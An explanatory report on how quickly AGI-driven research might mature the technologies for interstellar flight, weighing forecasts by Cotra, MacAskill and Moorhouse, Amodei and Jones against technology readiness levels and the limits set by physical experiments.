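# How fast AGI-driven research could mature the technologies for interstellar flight

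## The claim of decades of progress in years, and what has to be estimated

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft so far, moves at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 75,000 years to cover that distance. A craft flying at a tenth of the speed of light, more than 1,700 times as fast as Voyager 1, would arrive in a little over forty years. Engineers have published designs for such craft since at least the 1970s. Known physics permits them, but most of the hardware does not exist.

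Some forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to close that gap within a few years. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work of human experts, including research. A very large number of such AIs, working fast, might deliver compressed research, meaning progress in years that would have taken decades at the pre-AGI pace. Whether this would work for starships depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking and how much is building things, testing them and waiting for the results. The question here is only how long it would take to get the technologies working, leaving aside political delays and the industrial growth that a fleet of starships would require.

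### The claim

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made one of the strongest versions of the claim. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, quotes her argument that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably invent new technologies, including more powerful successors to themselves, radically faster than humans could. "A year or two into this process", she argues, they will likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular ...". The year or two begins when superhuman AI is already at work in great numbers. The word "develop" leaves open whether a spacecraft would have flown by the end of the second year or would exist only as a workable design.

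Cotra gave a more graded account in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, published in February 2026. She expects that in the early 2030s AI will probably outperform every human expert at any task that can be done remotely from a computer. She thinks that perhaps within another year or two, such AIs could control enough machinery, including chip factories and the supply of raw materials, to make more of themselves. She also describes a range of views among people who expect extreme change. At one end, AI suddenly becomes far more intelligent than humans and almost immediately invents probes that fly close to the speed of light. In other views, spaceships also approach the speed of light, but only after intermediate stages. She says these people all expect this to happen in the coming decades.

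"A year or two" and "the coming decades" can both be true, since the shorter period begins only once superhuman AI exists. They need very different evidence, though. In twenty years, engineers could build a long series of prototypes, using the results from each to improve the next, but in two years they could build very few unless each took only weeks to build and test.

Cotra also thinks there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from ours as much as ours does from that of hunter-gatherers, as if 10,000 years of progress had happened instead of 25. But how much change a "year of progress" represents depends on the period. In the same interview, she estimates that economic growth was perhaps 0.1% a year around 3000 BC, compared with 2% in today's leading economies, so the past 10,000 years contain far less change than 10,000 years at today's pace would.

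The essay *the future will be weirder than that*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that humans could reasonably expect to have self-replicating probes and molecular nanotechnology after another 500 years of science. Superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up might then need "five years or so". This estimate holds only if experiments, machining and flights also go a hundred times faster.

### The missing half of the argument

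In their Epoch essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho, who speak for themselves and not for Epoch as a whole, split the claim in two. The first part is that once AI research runs without humans, AIs will quickly get much better than today's experts. Denain and Ho find this quite plausible. The second part is that enough of these AIs could build starships in a couple of years, which assumes that the main obstacle is a shortage of very able workers. Denain and Ho object that although forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, almost nobody has worked out how hard a particular technology would be to develop.

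We cannot work out from economic forecasts alone how soon starships could be built. Rob Wiblin, Cotra's interviewer at 80,000 Hours, describes estimates of AGI's effect on growth that range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to an economy growing by 1,000% a year or more. A tenfold acceleration would, in the usual shorthand, pack a century of progress into a decade. But even if the dispute over growth were settled, we could not infer from a hundredfold rise in output whether anything had been sent to another star. Denain and Ho are also skeptical of analogies from biology, such as fruit fly populations that double in days. The flies show that physical things can multiply very fast, but they are only weak evidence that machines under AI control would.

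What they propose has three steps, which Epoch AI's essay lists as follows:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe: a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of light speed.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as how capable it is, how many copies run, how fast they think, how much computing each one needs and what machines they can move in the physical world.
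3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

The closest existing work is called exploratory engineering, which lays out detailed, physically plausible routes to a technology that nobody can yet build. One example is Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's plan for colonising the reachable universe. Such studies seldom specify who does the engineering. Denain and Ho can name only one public analysis that adds explicit assumptions about AI, which is Damon Binder's work on energy. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

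A sceptic can reply that the future is too uncertain for any of this. Against that, Epoch AI's essay offers two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of rocketry, argued that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires, 41 years before one first reached space. His argument rested on an equation:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, vₑ the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with propellant and m₁ its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 kilometres a second, so the full rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, if we ignore air resistance and the losses from climbing against gravity. Gunpowder, with an exhaust speed of around 1 kilometre a second, would need a ratio of about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore know, without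 building anything, that a rocket could escape the Earth on liquid fuel but not on gunpowder. The same formula rules out a chemical starship, because reaching a tenth of light speed with hydrogen and oxygen would need a mass ratio with nearly 3,000 digits.

The other success was the writer Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to place three satellites at fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, telephone and television signals around nearly the whole globe. He made it about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched.

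Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse if anyone could see all the failed attempts. The examples are also limited because Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that a technology could work, not when it would arrive. A reader in 1903 could not have used the rocket equation to tell whether spaceflight would come in 1910 or 1990. The essay partly concedes this when it calls its task easier than dating a technology, because the task is more about showing a plausible engineering route. Yet its third step requires an estimate of time. The two successes are little help with that estimate, so the evidence has to come from how long comparable machines took to build and test.

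### A scale for maturity

Defining a technology concretely includes saying when it is finished. The aerospace industry commonly measures this with the technology readiness level (TRL). According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels. The nine-level version dates from the 1990s, and the National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008) reprints the definitions of the nine levels from a 1995 white paper by NASA's John Mankins.

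NASA illustrates the two ends of the scale with the space shuttle's fuel cells. The table shows these fuel cells at every level, with the intermediate steps worked out from Mankins's definitions.

| TRL | What it requires | A hydrogen-oxygen fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists observe a basic principle | Hydrogen and oxygen combine and generate electricity |
| 2 | Someone formulates an application, still speculative | An engineer proposes a generator for spacecraft |
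| 3 | Experiments prove the concept | A single cell in a laboratory delivers the current that the idea depends on |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Cells, valves and controls run as one unit on a bench |
| 5 | Components work in a realistic environment | A more faithful unit feeds realistic loads in a thermal vacuum chamber |
| 6 | A representative model works in the relevant environment | A small version runs in orbit, if weightlessness affects how the cell sheds its water |
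| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale works in space | A prototype of about the final size runs on a test flight |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The shuttle's own unit passes them, on the ground or in space |
| 9 | The system succeeds on a real mission | The cells power the shuttle in flight |

Levels 1 and 2 mostly take observation and thought, so AI could presumably get through them quickly. From level 3 upward, someone has to build something and test it. Level 6 requires a test in space if the necessary conditions exist only there, and level 7 always requires one. Projects often skip level 7, which in the National Research Council's table is only for technology that is critical to the mission and relatively risky. A starship's engine is plainly both, so level 7 would apply to it.

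A high technology readiness level (TRL) also does not carry over to a new design. NASA says that a major improvement to the shuttle's fuel cell would start again at TRL 1, while the old cell stayed at 9. Mankins is less strict and would restart an upgrade at whatever level suits it. Under either rule, a working fusion power station on Earth would not make a fusion engine ready for flight.

The same NASA article gives one example of a technology that matured quickly. Chevrons, the saw-toothed metal edges that quieten some jet engines, have no moving parts and took about seven years to go from basic concept to commercial aircraft. The NASA manager Fay Collier called their rise "almost meteoric".

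From here on, a technology counts as mature when it reaches TRL 9, or TRL 8 if only the interstellar mission itself could provide the final proof. Without that exception, the definition would be useless for starships, because an engine might not be fully proven until it arrives. At a tenth of light speed, the trip to the nearest star takes 42 years, and research cannot shorten it for a craft of that speed.

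### The four technologies

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, releases energy on the scale the journey requires. Each kilogram of a craft at a tenth of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy. Burning a kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen releases about 1.3 × 10⁷ joules, roughly thirty million times less. Fusing a kilogram of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ joules. A fusion reactor could drive an engine and power the craft's equipment far from any star. Fusion can be developed without the other three technologies, although a reactor in flight would need a computer to run it.

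A fusion rocket cannot mature before fusion does, but some designs do not depend on fusion. *The Long Result*, an article on the Centauri Dreams website, describes a craft powered by a laser beam. The laser stays behind and can launch many missions, from heavy interplanetary craft to light interstellar probes. A delay in fusion would therefore hold up fusion rockets but not laser-driven craft. A small laser-driven probe is hard to stop, however, because there is no laser at its destination to slow it down.

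Self-replicating factories make copies of themselves from local material. In another star system, such a factory would turn an asteroid or a moon into more factories and eventually more probes, though a probe that only flies past its target doesn't need one. Within the Solar System, it could build large installations that a launch may require, such as laser arrays. Engineers measure a factory's independence by closure, the share of its own parts, by mass or by kind, that it can make from local material. A factory sent to another star depends on the other technologies more than anything else aboard does, because it needs propulsion to deliver and stop it, a power source, and computers that can run it without help.

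Radiation-tolerant computers that can run a craft without human help are the only item every design needs. A craft at Proxima Centauri would get a reply from Earth eight and a half years after sending a question, so it has to diagnose and repair its own faults. Cosmic rays damage the circuits of any spacecraft, and speed makes the damage worse. At a tenth of light speed, each hydrogen atom in the interstellar gas hits the front of the craft with nearly 5 million electronvolts of energy, as a particle of radiation would. The computers need power for the whole voyage, from fusion or another source. Engineers can otherwise develop them separately and do much of the testing on the ground.

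### Three cases for the AI

The last step before estimating is to specify what the AI can do and what it has to work with. Three cases cover most of what forecasters seem to mean.

- **Case 1:** AI equal to top human experts, very numerous and fast, working through today's laboratories and human technicians.
- **Case 2:** the same AI with capable robots and many more test facilities.
- **Case 3:** AI far beyond human experts, with the robots and facilities of Case 2.

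Only the physical means change between Case 1 and Case 2, and only the intelligence changes between Case 2 and Case 3, so comparing neighbouring cases shows the effect of each. The order also helps answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho argue that if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build some technology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too. The time estimated for Case 2 is therefore an upper limit for Case 3. If Case 2 takes thirty years, Case 3 may still take five, depending on how much the extra intelligence could speed up the slow parts.

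People who leave these assumptions unstated can seem to agree when they do not. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked who thought it more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten panellists raised their hands. Later, eight of the ten said they expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the moderator's definition. When Cotra pressed them, some switched to a much weaker definition of AGI, one that existing AI more or less met.

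Forecasters can just as easily seem to disagree when they hardly do. If one says that starship technology will take three years after AGI and another says thirty, the first may mean a working prototype of a gram-sized, laser-driven probe in Case 3, while the second may mean a fusion craft in Case 1 that carries a factory and has passed every qualification test. Each might accept the other's number once they had compared definitions. Even the term "near-light-speed" can cover very different requirements, because a kilogram at 99% of light speed has about 1,200 times the kinetic energy of a kilogram at 10%.

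Some of the disagreement is real. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars, about when AI and its machines could sustain themselves and grow without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty. But he grants that AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or longer before robots can do everything those people do at a reasonable cost. That arrangement is close to Case 1. His doubts are about the step from Case 1 to Case 2, and he cites robot hands that cannot match human touch, motors that wear out in a week, and technicians' unwritten knowledge of which setting a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that AIs could train on such knowledge or work it out by trial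 and error, and that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware.

Their dispute also shows why a forecast needs a stated starting point. A Case 2 schedule starts when the robots and test facilities are ready. It excludes the year or two Cotra allows for getting AIs their machinery, and the ten to twenty years Lee expects between a fully capable humanoid prototype and hundreds of millions of robots. Two people who agreed on every later step could therefore still differ by more than a decade on the date of the first starship.

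## How much faster research could go if thinking were the only input

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse first treat thinking as the only input to research, then estimate how much the need for physical experiments would reduce the speedup.

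To show what such a decade would be like, they replay the years from 1925 at ten times the speed. The first atomic bomb test then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The real gap was six and a half years, and engineers spent about half of it building and running the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. In the replay, engineers also build the plants ten times faster, which thought alone could not achieve.

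### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025 they estimated that AI effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the efficiency of running models was improving about tenfold a year and the computing capacity for running them was growing 2.5-fold. Their decade begins soon after parity, when AI contributes as much to research as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. They allow a few years for the extra effort to produce new technology.

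The argument holds even if the 25-fold yearly rate does not last. In the paper's conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing capacity for running AIs doubles. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold (10⁷) in a decade, to the equivalent of a hundred trillion researchers. In the aggressive scenario, the 25-fold rate continues and research effort grows about 10¹⁴-fold in a decade.

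### From effort to progress

Ten million times the effort would bring far less than ten million times the progress, for two reasons. First, researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work, an effect called "fishing out". MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Second, people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they find. This effect is called "stepping on toes".

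Economists put both effects into an idea production function, an equation that turns research effort into technological growth:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well parallel effort adds up, with 1 meaning no waste. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and colleagues in setting λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. With that λ, a hundred times as many researchers speed research up about 32-fold.

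If effort grows at a steady rate g₀, technology eventually grows at a steady rate of λg₀/β. For g₀ = 4%, this is 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as the ordinary pace. They measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A century at the ordinary pace multiplies productivity by about 3.5, so "a century of progress" means a rise of that size across the whole economy, whichever inventions produce it. They need not be the machines that people would otherwise have built by 2125.

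To fit that century into a decade, technology has to advance ten times as fast. Effort would have to jump 21.5-fold on the first day, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10, and then grow by 40% a year to keep pace as new ideas get harder to find. Over ten years this multiplies effort by about 620, hence the paper's figure of 600 or more. Without the initial jump, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that effort must roughly double every year, a total increase of about a thousandfold in ten years. Their conservative scenario provides ten thousand times that much and raises productivity about 50-fold, which they equate with more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

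### Reconstructing the calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse found the 300-year figure numerically. The formula below, reconstructed from their equation, shows which assumptions matter. In it, effort grows F-fold over ten years at a constant rate g = ln(F)/10, and a is the level of technology relative to its starting level.

1. At the start, technology grows at the ordinary rate, λg₀/β.
2. As effort rises and ideas get harder, the growth rate of a becomes (λg₀/β) × e^(λgt) × a^(−β), where t is the time in years.
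3. Multiplying both sides by β × a^β gives d(a^β)/dt = λg₀ × e^(λgt).
4. Adding this up over ten years gives a^β = 1 + (g₀/g)(F^λ − 1).
5. On the ordinary path, a^β would reach e^(λg₀Y) after Y years. Setting the two equal gives the number of ordinary years that the decade is worth:

Y = ln(1 + (g₀/g)(F^λ − 1)) / (λg₀)

If effort keeps growing at 4% a year, the formula gives ten years, as it should. It does not contain β, because fishing out slows the ordinary and accelerated paths alike and cancels when one is measured in years of the other. The result therefore depends almost entirely on F and λ.

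| λ | Speed-up from 100 times the effort | Ordinary years gained from 10⁷-fold growth | Growth in effort that a century in a decade requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 310 | about 900-fold |
| 0.75 | 32-fold | 280 | about 2,700-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 220 | about 27,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 3-fold | 86 | about 32-million-fold |

At the paper's own λ of 0.75, the formula gives 280 years of progress and a 33-fold rise in productivity, somewhat below the published 300 years and 50-fold. The published figures seem to be higher because they were calculated in yearly steps. If technology advances once a year, at the effort reached by the end of that year, the same equation gives 49-fold and about 313 years. The formula also requires more growth than the paper's 600-fold or thousandfold to reach a century of progress. This is partly due to the yearly steps and partly because effort that climbs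 smoothly stays low for most of the decade, whereas the 600-fold calculation has it jump on the first day. Neither difference changes the conclusion, since growth in the conservative scenario is thousands of times greater than even the higher requirement.

The answer falls slowly as λ drops from 1 to 0.5 because the penalty for rushing is subtracted from a large number of years. At 4% a year, human research effort would take about 400 years to grow ten-million-fold. When λ is not too small, the formula in effect subtracts from those 400 years a penalty of about 92/λ years for doing all the research in a rush. The penalty is 92 years at λ = 1 and 185 at λ = 0.5. Below λ = 0.5 the answer falls faster, and at λ = 0.25 it is less than a century even with ten-million-fold growth.

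### How far the curve can stretch

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5 for the economy as a whole. They also cite an argument that about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect is a fall in average ability, because the most talented people become researchers first. The average ability of AI copies would not fall as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for them. But copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, which would increase duplication.

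The larger doubt is whether any fixed λ holds over such a range. The historical estimate rests on a 20-fold rise in effort over ninety years, and the conservative scenario extends the same curve to a ten-million-fold rise in ten years. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested a curve that flattens much sooner, reasoning that extra researchers eventually have nothing to do but wait for experiments.

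Adding up effort as a single quantity also has odd consequences. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a standard model of AI research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the early GPT models. That is hard to believe, and a similar claim about rocket engine research would be too. MacAskill and Moorhouse have an answer, since their count assumes AI already at the level of human experts and leaves out the gains from making each AI smarter. But then the growth in effort partly goes into raising ability, and an equation that only counts researchers cannot show how much a given rise in ability would help.

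λ is probably lower for a single technology than for a whole economy. When the number of researchers doubles across an economy, the newcomers can spread into unexplored fields. A million AIs that all need the next result from the same fusion reactor can't do that. They can analyse the last result in more ways, but many will repeat one another's work. None of the λ values in the table comes from data on fusion or spacecraft.

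### The replies on physical experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and waiting times would hold progress back, and they expect less acceleration in fields such as high-energy particle physics and drug development. They still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not, and give three reasons.

The most important reason for the headline figure is that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics did not advance, large enough gains in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could bring the average up to a century of progress. Experimental fields would also gain from better theory, new analysis of old data and simulations that replace some tests.

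They also argue that AI would make far better use of each experiment. If laboratory time were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing the most informative tests and analysing the results. People would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and could run many experiments in parallel under AI direction until robots took over the work. This would move research from this report's Case 1 towards Case 2.

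Lastly, AI could do things no human team can, such as training for the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics only five years old, mastering many fields at once, or working on one problem for thousands of lifetimes. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what specialised AI can already do. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one, though they note that laboratory work also reveals details AlphaFold does not. However, AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. No comparable data exist for the inner wall of a fusion power plant after years of operation, because no such plant has run.

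To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in cognitive effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They support this with a version of the equation in which research effort combines cognitive effort with physical work and equipment. Cognitive effort gets a weight of 0.7, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. With that weight and λ = 0.75, the reconstructed formula gives about 170 years of progress in the decade if cognitive effort grows ten-million-fold, even if physical work and equipment do not grow at all, which is close to Case 1.

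That result is suspect because it requires today's laboratories and technicians to produce about seventeen times as much progress each year as they do now. Better choice of experiments might achieve that in some fields, but the equation implies it in every field, because it lets more thinking make up for any shortage of physical work, however severe. If a component has to survive a year at full power, the test takes a year, and better analysis can only reduce the number of such tests.

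### Why an average says little about fusion or propulsion

Research could advance by an average of a century in a decade without speeding up every technology. If half of all research, by weight, advanced by 190 years and the other half by only 10, the average would be 100 years, but technologies in the slower half would arrive no sooner than they would have anyway.

A starship has this problem because it can't leave until every technology it needs works, including the slowest to develop, and faster progress in mathematics can't make up for a missing engine. From TRL 3 upward, fusion and propulsion both depend on building and testing hardware, so much of their development is among the activities that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to speed up less. They also note in passing that the average is hard to define even for the economy, because a sector can shrink as a share of it while becoming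 more productive. American farming employed much of the labour force in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of national output. If the fast fields shrank in the same way, the slow ones would make up a growing share of the total.

Surveys already show some of this unevenness. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) reports on a study of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% of them said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, where formal rules are enough to check a proof, but a predicted protein function still has to be tested in a laboratory and a living system. The study recruited its scientists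 through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and a growing backlog does not show how much faster a typical project finishes. Still, the results are what one would expect if AI had made ideas easier to produce but not easier to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise describes validating AI-generated ideas as science's new bottleneck.

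The best reason to think the slow half would not stay slow, though, is that progress in one field helps others. Better software improves plasma simulations, and better materials improve both chips and engines. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these two feedback loops together outweigh fishing out. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point at which growth in the model would become infinite and the equations stop describing anything real.

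This only partly answers the objection from averages. If software research raises the productivity of fusion research, fusion cannot lag behind indefinitely. But the estimate for a starship depends on how large that effect is, which a simulation of overall growth does not show. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. In hardware research, those tasks include machining parts, assembling prototypes and operating test stands, so this condition assumes something like the robots of Case 2.

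The AI industry shows how feedback slows down when it depends on making physical things. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, compares three loops through which AI could improve AI. Better software can feed back within about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Better chip designs take many months, because factories have to adopt them and then produce a stock of new chips. Building new chip factories takes years. Forethought expects these lags to shrink as AI improves the technology, but to stay in the same order.

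### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

All these models assume that AI can replace researchers. AI research is the natural place to look for early signs of this, since the companies that build the models also use them most heavily. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components of the work with humans still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

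A month later, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His interview is described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements need not conflict. In the idea production function, effort has to keep rising just to hold the pace steady, because ideas get harder to find, so AI could be contributing a great deal to a lab whose progress is no faster than before. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview, or an executive may have described the same facts more favourably.

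The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, interprets the trend as acceleration. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), it moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because it estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Its forecasters now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Google's finding concerns a different organisation, so both could be right, but they are hard to compare without agreed measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that benchmarks, the main source of data so far, may not reflect how much work AI automates in practice. It proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour.

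Google and the AI Futures Project both looked at work in which researchers write code, run it on existing computers and read the results off a screen, not at hardware research. An AI that writes the code can run the experiment too. Forethought gives several reasons to expect even chip research to follow later: specialists teach much of what they know through apprenticeship, the tasks are more varied, and the experiments have to be done physically. All three apply at least as strongly to fusion reactors and spacecraft engines.

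The evidence on AI research is therefore useful mainly for estimating when the starting conditions of Case 1 might arrive. If AI doubled the pace of AI research next year, a fusion laboratory might get AGI sooner, but its next reactor would take just as long to build unless the AI could also shorten the construction. A flat pace at Google also wouldn't show that AI is useless to engineers, because a team that can test only one engine a year could still gain a great deal from choosing a better engine to test.

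## How experiments and equipment limit the speed-up

How much an engine team gains from better ideas depends on what else it is short of. Economists call the gain from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gets very little from hiring another pilot. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to AI and asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. In his terms, a bottleneck is an input that limits the whole project because AI labour cannot replace it.

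He guesses that five factors will limit even very capable AI:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, materials and machines take their own time to respond, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
- Lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
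- Human constraints, such as laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Human constraints mostly fall outside the question here. The other four all apply to starships.

Amodei imagines millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects them to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that they could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments and hardware design take a minimum amount of time and scientists have to repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

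His tenfold figure rests on his view that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of biology's progress, and that many of these discoveries do not depend on one another. Some came late only because nobody had the idea. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. A fusion engine offers fewer chances for such independent discoveries because its magnets, fuel supply and chamber wall all have to work together. Engineers cannot finish testing the engine until they have a good version of each.

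### How much a bottleneck costs

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a model. Jones treats research as a collection of tasks, such as planning an experiment, running it and analysing the data, and asks how much progress a laboratory can buy with a fixed budget. The answer depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and a number θ (theta) that measures how badly weakness in one task holds back the rest. In simplified form:

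rate of progress = B × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task and B stands for everything else that affects progress. At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, so high output on one task can make up for low output on another. At θ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest outputs. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, so only the lowest output counts. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one output grows without limit, the ordinary average does too, but the harmonic mean only approaches 2 and the minimum stays at 1.

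Now suppose that AI makes some tasks costless, and that these tasks used to take up a share s of the budget. Progress per dollar can then rise at most by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

This gain has two sources. The laboratory can spend the freed money on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their output by 1/(1 − s). The tasks AI has taken over also no longer limit the others, which multiplies progress again, by (1 − s)^(1/θ). At θ = −1 the two factors are equal, so the cap is 1/(1 − s)².

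| Share of the budget that AI cannot reduce | Cap at θ = −1/2 | Cap at θ = −1 | Cap as θ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.6-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 30% | 37-fold | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 10% | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |

The last column matches Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much extra processors can speed up a program. Liang, in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), gives it as

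speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

where p is the share of the work that the computer can divide among N processors. However large N becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p). Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science: if AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole gets done about 65% faster. Infinitely fast AI would only raise that to 67%.

Jones links Amdahl's law to θ = −1. The link holds if every task keeps the inputs it had before. In his model, however, the laboratory moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks, so the cap at θ = −1 is the square of the cap given by Amdahl's law.

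Jones's best-known figures assume θ = −1 and a budget with two thirds spent on people. If infinitely productive AI took over 90% of the tasks that humans now do, progress per dollar could rise 225-fold. If it took over only 25%, the limit would be 4-fold. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive it is at them. Beyond that point, the productivity needed for a tenfold gain falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. AI has to become about 100 times as productive if it takes over 60% of them, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%.

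The 225-fold cap applies only if the other third of the budget, which pays for things like buildings, materials, telescopes and particle accelerators, also becomes infinitely productive. If that third stays as expensive as before while AI does 90% of the human work for free, 40% of the original budget remains and the cap drops to about 6-fold. In a similar but smaller example from Jones, infinitely productive machines would speed up progress 2.25-fold with no further automation of human work, but only 1.44-fold if AI could do just half of what the machines do.

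All this depends on θ. The equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse used to allow for physical limits behaves like θ = 0, where the cap disappears. Jones cites earlier work in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they compared teams of people, so their estimate measures how much a weak colleague holds back a strong one. A shortage of test stands could hold a team back more or less than that. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics, his own field, has not advanced nearly that much faster.

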